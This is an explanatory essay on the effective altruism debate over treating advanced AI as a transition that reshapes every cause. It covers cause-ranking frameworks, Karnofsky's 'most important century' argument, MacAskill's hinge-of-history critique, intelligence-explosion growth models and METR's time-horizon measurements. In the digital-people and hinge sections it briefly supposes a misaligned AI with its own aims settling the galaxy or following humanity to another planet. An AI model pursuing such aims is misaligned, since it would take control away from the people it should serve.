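# Advanced AI as a transition that changes every cause: the arguments, the changes in practice and the critics

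## What does it mean to call AI a transition and not one cause among many?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of organisations that try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good per dollar or hour. Its members compare very different problems to decide where to give and work, and they call each broad problem a cause area. Familiar examples are global health, farmed animal welfare and biosecurity (preventing pandemics, natural or man-made). Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has long been treated as another cause area. Some people in and around the movement now think this classification is wrong, because advanced AI would change the conditions under which people work on everything else. They speak of an AI transition, the period in which societies move from today's AI to AI that does most intellectual work.

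William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of EA's founders, wrote in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that people get confused when they think of "AI" as a cause area and not as "a certain set of predictions about the world" with "implications for most things you might care about". His example is global development, where someone who takes the predictions seriously would ask how to structure the transition to benefit the poor as much as possible.

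That seems right, but a donor can't decide how to use her money from predictions alone, and people who share MacAskill's predictions draw quite different conclusions from them. To understand where they disagree, readers need to know how effective altruists rank causes and what they mean by half a dozen terms.

### How effective altruists compare causes

Donors tend to choose a cause because it is familiar or because it has touched their own family. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, has directed over $5 billion in grants since 2014 and regards the choice of cause as the most important decision a donor makes. In *Strategic Cause Selection* it sets out three criteria for that decision:

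- Importance: how many individuals the problem affects, and how deeply.
- Neglectedness: how little money and attention the problem gets from everyone else. Where few donors have been, the cheap opportunities are often still there.
- Tractability: whether more funding would lead to significant progress.

Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but receives about a hundred times the research money, so tuberculosis scores higher on neglectedness. Lead poisoning did well on every criterion. It kills over 1.5 million people a year and attracted only $10–15 million in annual philanthropy before 2024. When the authorities in Bangladesh acted against lead in turmeric, blood lead levels there fell by roughly 30%. Over the past decade the funder has given more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability, because it found tractability hard to judge a few years ahead.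 That change favours very large and uncertain problems such as AI.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, turned the criteria into quantities in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Multiplied together, they give the good that an extra dollar does:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

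The fractions on the right are, in order, importance, tractability and neglectedness. For example, if ending a hypothetical disease would be worth 100 million years of healthy life, the world spent $1 billion a year on it, and doubling that spending would remove 1% of the problem, the second billion would buy a million healthy years at $1,000 each. Real problems differ so much (about $300 billion a year goes to global health, under $100 million to factory farming) that 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean a tenfold difference.

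The answer depends on how broadly one defines a problem. As 80,000 Hours concedes, "combating malaria" will always look better than "global health", because malaria is an unusually promising part of global health. Tractability is typically the hardest factor to score because it requires a guess about the future, but every number in the invented example is partly such a guess. If AI is about to change how fast laboratories find drugs or how much money governments have, all of those numbers may be wrong, so even a donor with no interest in AI needs a view on it.

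### The vocabulary of advanced AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, set out the term for the funder's purposes and added a more detailed test in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It is enough for AI to be able to do, without human help, all the scientific work behind another technology that drives such a revolution. AI also meets the test if it can do, at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages in 2016. It can also meet the test by being the main driver of the change itself, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons could be.

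This is a very high bar. Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Karnofsky's, found that most people who encountered the definition mistook it for a reference to a "fourth industrial revolution", a term that usually means something much smaller. His *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the first industrial revolution was far larger than any that followed the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. The comparison is still loose. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says it is far from obvious what a change comparable to the industrial revolution would amount to, and two people who both expect "transformative" AI may be expecting very different worlds.

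Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as the Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* entry notes, while the other common terms describe abilities. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Researchers disagree about the exact definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard, and tests for it with cognitive test batteries used on people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this and several rival definitions, partly because it holds that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

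Karnofsky deliberately chose a broader term than these. A system that only read the scientific literature, generated hypotheses and designed experiments might transform the world even if it were poor at much else. This matters quite a lot for a malaria charity, because many new drugs could arrive before AGI.

One route from AGI to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. Forethought's *About us* page says its researchers expect "a century’s worth of progress compressed into years" once AI can substitute for human researchers.

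Aligned AI is AI that reliably does what its developers or users intend. This leaves open whose intentions count and whether they are good. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to EA, gives the example in *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* of an AI aligned with the preferences that most people reveal in their behaviour. Such an AI might make factory farming more efficient and profitable rather than try to end it. The worry becomes much more serious if the result is lock-in, a state in which values, institutions or power relations become very hard to change for a very long time.

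### Three claims and a malaria charity

Someone who says that AI changes everything may be making any of these claims, or all of them at once:

- The priority claim: AI is the most important single cause.
- The context claim: AI changes the problems, tools and time horizons of every cause, so each needs a new strategy.
- The yardstick claim: people should judge work in any cause chiefly by its effect on how the AI transition goes.

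Consider what each would mean for the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for insecticide-treated bednets.

A donor who accepts the priority claim, and has no special reason to keep funding malaria work, moves her money to AI work, though she can still believe that nets save lives. Rethink Priorities separates two arguments that people often confuse: that AI *undercuts* other work (makes it useless, or nearly so) and that AI *outweighs* it (an extra dollar does more good if spent on AI work). The priority claim needs only the second.

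80,000 Hours makes the priority claim. It has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016, and *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) says that most of the very best ways to have impact with a career now involve helping the transition to a world with AGI go well. Part of its case is that the problem is tractable, because there is a window in which to influence AGI before laws and norms are set. Another part is the problem's importance, which the framework scores using judgement. Its rubric gives a 1% cut in the risk of human extinction the same score as saving a billion years of healthy life every year. 80,000 Hours describes such exchange rates as extremely uncertain, and a donor with other values can use a different one.

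Under the context claim, the charity keeps fighting malaria but changes its plans for ten or fifteen years ahead. The claim hardly affects the nets it buys now. As one reader pointed out in reply to Rethink Priorities, a net lasts only about three years, so AI would have to change things very soon to make today's purchase a mistake. Over the longer term, AI may well produce new malaria drugs, and no powerful industry stands to gain from using AI to hinder the fight against malaria. But Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on global health in an era of transformative AI suggests that AI will speed up molecular design and the choice of drug targets far more than the clinical trials, regulatory review and manufacturing needed to get a drug to patients. Trial sites and competent regulators in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) take years to build. So a malaria funder who accepts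 this picture might spend less on searching for compounds and more on the capacity to test and deliver them.

The economy around the charity may change as well. Coefficient Giving describes one possible future in which explosive growth makes it technically possible to eliminate poverty rapidly. In another, AI takes over call-centre and software work, and poorer countries lose labour tax revenue, which weakens their health systems. A charity that hopes to hand its net campaigns over to a health ministry eventually would have to plan for both.

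The yardstick claim has the odder implication that deaths averted are no longer the main thing that counts in a bednet charity's favour. The charity would keep its funding only if it helped the transition go well, which it might. Rethink Priorities argues that a healthier, wealthier and more unified world would cope better with an AI upheaval, and the charity could make its case on those grounds. It could also lose its money to a programme that saves far fewer people but strengthens an institution that will matter when AI arrives.

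80,000 Hours applies a test of this kind to its own output. For each possible project, its staff ask “How much does this work help make AI go better?” rather than how AI-related the work is, so a topic outside AI can pass. *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, by one of its staff, uses similar reasoning to defend movement-building by its effect on AI. However, 80,000 Hours says that not everyone trying to maximise the impact of their career should be working on AI.

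### Accepting the context claim alone

A malaria specialist might expect AI-made drugs within fifteen years and rewrite her plans accordingly, yet still reject the priority claim because she doubts that her money or skills would affect how a few companies build AI. An important problem is not a good cause if it isn't also tractable. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which lies behind almost two thirds of ill health and which few researchers try to prevent, but which many scientists believe is very hard to solve. She would then plan around AI as a farmer plans around a changing climate. She can also reject the yardstick claim, since a child saved by a net next year has been saved whatever happens with AI afterwards. Rethink Priorities similarly argues that leaving AI out of one's plans may be irresponsible, but that it does not follow that working on something else is irresponsible.

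The context claim and the priority claim are not fully separate. If AI changes every cause, then influence over AI is valuable to every cause, so anyone who accepts the context claim has a reason to raise AI's score for importance. But the context claim alone gives no reason to raise AI's scores for neglectedness or tractability, which the priority claim also needs. Another reader objected to Rethink Priorities that people who ask whether AI makes their present work useless may settle for small adjustments and never ask whether they could do far more good elsewhere. That is a fair warning about how people reason, but it doesn't show that the specialist has reasoned badly.

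Coefficient Giving's call for proposals, which Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertised in June, is close to a pure case of the context claim. It treats AI as something that may reshape which health problems are tractable, but keeps the old questions of "who is helped, by how much, at what cost", and compared to what alternative. A separate fund covers catastrophic AI risk. The call offers $10–30 million, a modest sum so far for a funder that directed over $1 billion in 2025. Coefficient Giving admits that the vast majority of its work on health, science and growth is not focused on the possibility of transformative AI. Jeremy Klemin reported in the funder's newsletter an additional $175 million for 2026 to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends programmes such as bednets.

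The people who hold some version of these views are mainly at Forethought, the Oxford research nonprofit where MacAskill works, at 80,000 Hours, and in parts of Coefficient Giving. Opposition comes partly from within EA. *The soul of EA is in trouble* objects to organisations that treat the analysis as finished and steering AI as the answer, and MacAskill describes people who want the movement to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. Others reject the underlying forecast, which Muehlhauser acknowledged to be very contentious, and without it there is little reason to accept any of the three claims.

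## Why might this century be the most important in history?

In 2021, Holden Karnofsky defended a forecast of this kind in a series of posts on his blog, Cold Takes, collected as *The Most Important Century*. He concluded from it that the twenty-first century could be the most important ever for humanity. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell to look for charities with good evidence behind them, and he said this conclusion was very far from where he had expected to end up. The philosopher Derek Parfit had made a similar claim about "the next few centuries" in 1984, but in his written work he asserted it without argument.

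### The argument in steps

The posts cover a lot of ground. With the help of Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, which is Karnofsky's own summary, one can reconstruct the argument like this:

1. The world economy grows much faster now than it did for nearly all of history, and it can't keep growing at this rate for long on a historical scale.
2. AI that automates scientific research could make growth far faster still, and there is a good chance that someone will build it this century. A deeply unfamiliar future could then be only decades away.
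3. Digital people and the settlement of space could make the civilisation that follows both vast and stable, perhaps for billions of years.
4. So whatever people (or machines) decide at the start may persist, and people alive this century have a chance to influence it.

The argument that AI will speed up growth rests on an old feedback loop. For most of economic history, more food meant more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas produced more food. Karnofsky illustrates this with eight people and eight units of food. If each person has one idea that raises food output by half, output grows by a factor of 1.5⁸, or about 26, and the resulting 205 units feed 205 people, who have 205 ideas. The loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when extra resources began to make people richer instead of more numerous. AI that does research would restore it, because a richer economy can build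 more AI. Karnofsky calls such AI PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". In standard growth models, a technology that fully automates innovation sends productivity to infinity this century. This result depends heavily on the automation being complete, and Karnofsky concedes in an appendix to the series that he should have said more about how complete it has to be.

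Digital people are Karnofsky's main example of how a society could become so stable. They would be fully conscious people made of software, living in virtual environments, and someone could copy them, run them faster or reset them. They might live without disease or poverty. But whoever designed the environment could also make it reset whenever, for example, a certain religion lost its dominance, and a ruler with that control might never lose power. If digital people settled other planets, mined them for materials and ran on starlight, the founders' values could last across the galaxy for billions of years. A misaligned AI with its own aims could settle the galaxy instead. Karnofsky doesn't assume that any of this would be good. No society in history has come close to such stability, and he admits in another appendix that the series doesn't explain enough about how AI would cause lock-in.

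Karnofsky replies to readers who find all this too wild that the alternatives are wild too. Even if humanity settled the galaxy only after 100,000 years of stagnation and collapsing civilisations, that delay would be narrower than a pixel on a timeline of the galaxy's history, and we would still be among the first of a staggering number of people. This is a fair point about our era, but it does little to show that our century is special, because 100,000 years contain a thousand centuries. Karnofsky grants in the Cold Takes series that the slower view lacks the same urgency for our generation.

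### Two per cent a year for 8,200 years

Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, tries to show that present growth is temporary. He assumes that the world economy grows by 2% a year after inflation, which is about the recent rate in the United States and lower than the rate for the world as a whole. It then doubles roughly every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it has multiplied by

1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

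To count the atoms in the galaxy he takes a high estimate of the Milky Way's mass and treats all of it as hydrogen, the lightest atom, so that any error makes the count too large:

(4.5 × 10¹² solar masses × 2 × 10³⁰ kg) ÷ 1.67 × 10⁻²⁷ kg ≈ 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms

Every atom in the galaxy would have to support five or six economies the size of today's world economy. Nobody could bring in more atoms from outside, because leaving the galaxy within 8,200 years would require travelling much faster than light.

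Economic output measures value, not matter, so some readers replied that people could keep improving life with the same materials. Karnofsky responded in a follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. In his original post, he had already allowed that such technology is imaginable, but thought it would require a greater transformation of society than all of history so far. A separate argument from physics sets much earlier limits. According to Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, if energy use keeps growing at its historical pace, waste heat alone would boil water at the Earth's surface in a little over 400 years, whatever the energy source. An economy with a fixed energy supply can't grow forever either, because efficiency has limits.

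The calculation shows convincingly that growth has to change at some point in the next eighty or so centuries, but it proves little about this one. A gentle slowdown beginning in the year 6000 would fit as well as an explosion in 2040, and the calculation doesn't involve AI. Karnofsky lists three ways the present rate could end: stagnation, explosion and collapse. He doesn't think stagnation is the most likely, because growth has accelerated over the long run, although it has been fairly steady over the last few generations. His colleague David Roodman fitted a curve to the long-run history that goes to infinity this century, but Karnofsky notes an open debate about whether the curve has the right shape.

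He also mentions Isaac Asimov's chronology of science and discovery, which starts in 4 million BC but gives 553 of its 654 pages to the years after 1500. He admits that such books may favour the recent past. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the same warning about lists of milestones, since people collectively remember fewer events from the more distant past, but argues that the very greatest milestones would probably remain important even after allowing for this bias.

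The case for this century in particular depends on forecasts of AI. In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He relied mainly on a method called "biological anchors", which uses human brains and all of animal evolution as reference points to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, and then estimates when someone could afford it. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky says there is no robust expert consensus to check this against because, in his view, no field of experts studies the question. Forecasters still differ by decades, and Forethought's *Broad Timelines* cites one whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

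These are probabilities that transformative AI arrives. He gave a separate probability of 15–30% that this century is the most important, "in one sense or another". If the century's importance depends on AI, the two sets of figures imply that he would give it less than even odds of being the most important even if transformative AI arrived.

### MacAskill's case against the hinge of history

This idea was popular in the effective altruism movement before Karnofsky wrote about it. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) had the impression that many longtermists he knew would give it a probability above 30%. (Longtermists hold that the value of our actions depends mainly on their effects on the very long-run future.) He thought this was much too high, and developed his reasons in a chapter on Parfit's phrase "the hinge of history".

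In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) formulates the hinge claim as the claim that we are among the very most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. He defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good that a person can do by directly spending a unit of resources then, rather than investing it. By this definition, a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one. MacAskill chose the definition because it bears on whether donors should give now or later. At a real return of 5%, a fund grows 17,000-fold in 200 years. If its return beats the growth of the world economy by one percentage point, its share of the world economy grows sevenfold over that period. A longtermist therefore has a strong reason to save, unless the present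 offers unusually good opportunities.

His first argument is that we should start with a very low prior (the probability one gives a claim before looking at the evidence for it). If we know nothing about how funny someone in Scotland is, the chance that they are one of the hundred funniest people there is 100 in 5.4 million. By the same rule, if a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that we are among the million most influential people is one in a million trillion, about the same as dealing a royal flush three times in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are still to come, it is one in 100 million. A civilisation that lasts a billion years has ten million centuries, and Karnofsky accepts that the prior for any single one being the most important is therefore tiny.

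Evidence can overcome a tiny prior. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet when the cards are dealt face up, you believe the order you see. MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is more like a pack that comes out in perfect order, two to ace in every suit, which would make you suspect that nobody had shuffled it. He likewise suspects a mistake in the reasoning behind the hinge claim. People easily see the importance of events around them. When the philosopher Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to unify China, he called it "the one moment in 10,000 ages". People who want more done about extinction risk, among whom MacAskill counts himself, are also tempted to overstate it.

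He then asks how strong the evidence would have to be. Raising the probability of a claim from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor (the number by which evidence multiplies the odds of a claim) of about 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of significance provides about 3. The arguments for a coming lock-in are informal, and outsiders have hardly tested them. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* similarly argues that longtermism's claims about the future are implausible to begin with and that their defenders haven't offered enough evidence.

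The second argument is that our descendants will presumably know more than we do. Influence has grown with knowledge so far, so MacAskill expects the most influential people to come later. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, that mice came from piles of straw and that slavery was natural. We would much rather he had passed his money on to us than spent it on his own idea of the long-run good. MacAskill thinks the same is true, though less clearly, of people in 1920 and 1970, who knew far less than we do about existential risks. We still don't know how AI and synthetic biology will develop, or how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous value, and a better answer to either question could change where the money should go.

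### Replies about priors and early people

*The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (Mogensen, 2023) criticises both arguments and finds unresolved ambiguities in the definition of influence. Other replies concern our place near the start of history, since people who live earlier have more future to affect. MacAskill accepts this but thinks the effect is small, because even the first person had only twice as many lives ahead of her as the median person.

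He takes the small size of present civilisation more seriously. While everyone lives on one planet, a given sum of money is a larger share of total resources, one person can reach almost anyone else, and a single disaster could end civilisation. He says this deserves a "major update", but he remains unconvinced. Settling a second planet would protect best against a large asteroid, and the chance of a collision is only about one in a hundred million per year. A misaligned superintelligence could probably follow us to another planet. Humanity may also well stay mostly on Earth for thousands of years, and then people in the year 4000 would have the same advantages as we do.

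Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a book on existential risk, proposes a different prior, called a Jeffreys prior, which makes it less improbable at the outset that we are among the most influential people. MacAskill objects that the results vary greatly with which group of people one counts, and that the same prior would make it very likely that the most influential people lived in the past. He prefers to leave the prior unchanged and treat the advantages of living early as evidence.

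That may be the cleaner method, but it makes MacAskill's case weaker than it first appears, because some of this evidence is not informal. We can measure how fast the economy grows. MacAskill calls rapid growth the strongest argument against him, since a period that moves quickly through possible inventions is more likely to hit on the decisive ones. He says that anyone who gives even a 10% chance to the most influential time being one of unusually fast growth should give at least a 10% chance to it falling within the 10,000-year period we live in. If that 10% is spread evenly over the 82 centuries that growth could last by Karnofsky's calculation, this century gets a chance of about 1 in 800. To raise that to 1 in 10, the arguments about AI need a Bayes factor of about 90. Factors from independent evidence multiply, so that is equivalent to roughly four of the trials that MacAskill uses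 for comparison. Starting from 1 in 100 million, it would take about fifteen trials.

Forecasts of AI may not deserve that much weight, and the initial 10% is a guess. But it is no longer absurd to require that much of them. As MacAskill rightly insists, the growth rate gives no reason to favour this century over the next thirty, so any such reason has to come from the forecasts.

The argument from ignorance has a different weakness: later people can't apply their better knowledge to a decision that someone has already made. If AI brings lock-in or extinction in 2060, a fund that matures in 2220 is too late. MacAskill knows this, but the model he uses includes the yearly risk of such an event in a discount rate, which is separate from influentialness. A donor has to consider both, so it may be right for her to spend now even if people in 2220 would spend more wisely given the chance.

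### A vague claim and a long chain

Karnofsky never provides a measure of importance, and without one nobody can check whether this century is the most important. In a supplementary post he offers two senses of the phrase. The first is that humans in their present form will stop being "the main force in world events" this century, which builds part of his argument into the definition. He also candidly writes that he chose the phrase as a wake-up call, and that the general idea would survive if the title turned out to be wrong. This makes the claim very hard to refute. It also means that he and MacAskill may not contradict each other, since our century could be pivotal, as the hunter-gatherer's moment was, even if nobody in it knows how to spend money well.

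The length of the argument is another problem. In his blog post *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?*, Philip Trammell, who built the model of philanthropic timing that MacAskill uses, describes what happens when a case rests on many fuzzy but plausible inferences. Suppose there are ten steps, and a tenth of the remaining readers reject each one. Only about 35% of readers accept the conclusion. Yet nine in ten of the people who considered any given step accepted it, so believers can truthfully tell each sceptic that nearly everyone who considered her objection rejected it. The believers will feel very secure, although about two-thirds of readers disagreed with them somewhere. Trammell concludes that widespread disagreement is itself some evidence against an argument, even when each objection looks weak.

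This should lower confidence in Karnofsky's conclusion, though it is hard to say by how much. Some people stop reading because they are bored or dislike science fiction, which is weak evidence about whether the argument is sound. Some of the steps could also be true even if others are false. For example, AI could transform the economy this century even if digital people are impossible and no one ever leaves the solar system.

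### Does it have to be the most important century ever?

For most practical purposes, it doesn't matter whether this century is the most important of all time. A donor choosing between giving now and saving, for example, only has to compare the present with later times that her money can reach. MacAskill accepts this and agrees that the claim is much more plausible if it covers only the next thousand years. He still doubts it, because fast growth and life on a single planet would plausibly make any of the next few centuries as influential as ours. But a 200-year fund would be useful only if markets, property rights and like-minded heirs also survived the AI transition. A donor who shares Karnofsky's probabilities has good reason to spend much of her money in the coming decades.

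The context claim requires even weaker assumptions. A malaria funder who shifts money from the search for compounds to trial sites has to believe only that AI will change drug discovery within the period she plans for. Her decision doesn't depend on how many people will live after her. MacAskill's prior is low only because he assumes an astronomical future population, so it doesn't affect her decision either.

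The priority claim holds only if an extra dollar does more good when spent on AI than on anything else available today. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone now alive would be terrible even if humanity had only a few centuries left, so the claim could hold without a galactic future if the risk is substantial and money can reduce it. Karnofsky was cautious about that last condition in 2021. He thought it was hard to tell whether many actions would make things better or worse, so he advised readers to take "robustly good actions" and otherwise to put themselves in a position to help later.

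The yardstick claim comes closest to depending on the whole argument. A child's life saved this year counts for little beside some small effect on the AI transition only if the stakes of the transition are enormous. It is hard to justify stakes that large without assuming lock-in and a very long future, which are the parts of Karnofsky's case with the least evidence.

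## Will AI change the world quickly, or spread slowly like earlier technologies?

Even a charity that isn't concerned with the far future has to guess what the next ten years will look like. Many ten-year plans written now will fail if AI transforms medicine, work and government by 2036, but most will need only small changes if it spreads as slowly as earlier technologies did.

Two works from spring 2025 reach opposing conclusions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI that can do the work of human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the large effects to take decades, because people and organisations have to change before they can use an invention well.

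### How a century could fit into a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare two growth rates. The world's human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers it would take to contribute as much, and they estimate its growth from the trends of early 2025:

- Developers used about 4.5 times more computing power for their largest training runs each year, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance about threefold. Together these amount to a gain of more than tenfold a year.
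- If developers spent that whole gain on running models more cheaply, the same chips could run about ten times as many copies each year.
- The stock of chips available for running models grew about 2.5-fold a year.

Ten times 2.5 gives 25-fold growth a year, an increase of 2,400%, or 600 times the 4% for humans. This growth has little effect on total research while AI contributes only a small part of it. That changes at what MacAskill and Moorhouse call parity, when AI contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would. They think parity is likely within two decades and fairly likely within years. From then on, total research effort grows at close to AI's rate.

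To find out how much effort a century in a decade would take, they use a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, since researchers who work at the same time sometimes duplicate each other's results, and β at 2.4, since ideas get harder to find as technology advances. With 4% more researchers a year, technology grows by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year, which they take as the normal rate. Making it grow ten times faster straight away requires 21.5 times the effort (21.5^0.75 ≈ 10), and effort must then grow by 40% a year to keep up that pace:

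21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620

So research effort has to rise about 600-fold over the decade, or roughly double every year. Their conservative scenario assumes that training runs have stopped growing by the time AI reaches parity. Each year, algorithms improve 2.5-fold and the stock of chips doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold. Over a decade that is about ten million-fold, and the equation gives more than 300 years of progress.

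The conservative scenario doesn't include an intelligence explosion. Such an explosion would keep accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubled the performance of AI software, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is about as likely as not.

### Experiments, equipment and waiting

The equation counts only thinking, but research also needs laboratories, pilot plants and experiments, and some experiments can't begin until earlier ones have finished. A human drug trial can't finish until patients' bodies have had time to respond. AI development also has physical limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect training runs to grow about another 10,000-fold before shortages of power, and perhaps of chips and data, constrain them.

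MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that all this would slow progress, but argue that it wouldn't prevent a century's worth of progress in a decade. Researchers could use AI to put the equivalent of millions of years of thought into designing the best possible experiments. They could also reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and build robots to run the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that the rate of progress is an average over all fields. Even with no progress in medicine, the world could still make a century's worth of progress overall if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields moved fast enough.

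That last reply preserves the headline claim but makes it much less useful to most charities. A century of progress in mathematics doesn't help a rural clinic until somebody turns it into something the clinic can use. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves name drug development as a field where progress would be less explosive.

Their conclusion also depends on the form of the equation. In a footnote, they credit Philip Trammell with an alternative in which growth rises with the logarithm of research effort, because AI would finish the work it can do in parallel and then have to wait for experiments. Ten million times the effort would then raise annual growth from 1.5% to 19.6%, a thirteenfold speed-up. In the original equation, the same effort multiplies growth by about 180,000, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. The thirteenfold speed-up is still more than the tenfold they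 need, but it also omits that allowance, and they concede that with this alternative the case "no longer seems clear".

It is hard to say which version is right. By the estimate they use, the effective number of researchers in the world rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020. An equation fitted to that experience could greatly overestimate or underestimate the effect of a ten-million-fold increase.

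### Invention, products and diffusion

Drawing on the history of how technologies spread, Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention (a new capability) from innovation (a product that uses it) and diffusion (its slow uptake by society). In an example from Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, a better language model is an invention and a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, but diffusion requires law firms to adopt the tool in large numbers. Most advances in generative AI so far have been inventions. Narayanan's slides divide diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. For example, individuals already use AI code editors to make simple apps, but software tailored closely to each person would require deeper changes in how people make and use it.

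Even turning a model into a product is hard. People expect software to do the same thing every time, one of the pair explains for O'Reilly, and developers are still working out how to build that from unreliable language models. So a model's good test results don't show that a product built on it will be useful.

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, reasonably objects that gradual effects wouldn't show that AI is continuous with past technologies, since the effects may be gradual only at first. The argument from diffusion is strongest for hospitals, schools and governments, where most charities work. It is weaker for AI companies, which are the first users of the models they invent. They can apply these models to their own research, where an intelligence explosion would start, without waiting for a law firm or a health ministry to change.

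### Acemoglu's forecast

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quantified the slow view in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. As a hypothetical example, if AI affected 5% of the economy's tasks and made each 13% cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.65%.

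MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add 1.1 to 1.6% to GDP in total over the decade. The American economy has grown by about 3% in a typical year since 1947. Acemoglu thinks even his productivity figure may be too high, because the early studies covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, while many of the remaining tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success.

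*Contra Acemoglu on AI* notes that many other academic economists expect far larger effects than Acemoglu does, and disputes his treatment of the ways AI could raise productivity. His calculation holds only if AI's benefits come from doing existing tasks more cheaply, so it can't be evidence against MacAskill and Moorhouse, whose argument is about new technology.

The decade isn't over, so nobody can check the forecast yet. Its inputs look old, however, because Acemoglu used estimates available in 2024 and AI systems can now do much longer pieces of work. Adoption has moved more slowly. The share of firms that tell the US Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. At that pace, it would take about ten more years for four in five firms to use AI,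 although adoption often speeds up partway through. Firms that say they use AI may also use it for very little.

### How long a task can AI finish?

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known measure of progress. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed at a chosen rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. Most of the tasks are in software. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, and the results generally stayed within the earlier margins of error.

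From 2019 through 2025, the 50% horizon doubled a little less than twice a year. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model then, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor soon reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

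The 12-hour estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The models could already do nearly all the tasks in the test, which included few very long ones, and METR had only guessed how long a person would need for many of those. METR considers measurements above 16 hours on that set unreliable. Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a straight line on METR's chart doesn't mean that AI has been improving at a steady rate.

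METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results. According to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse at work that needs judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of problems whose answers a computer can check, but choosing a research direction is much harder to train this way. Kapoor wasn't surprised by the result.

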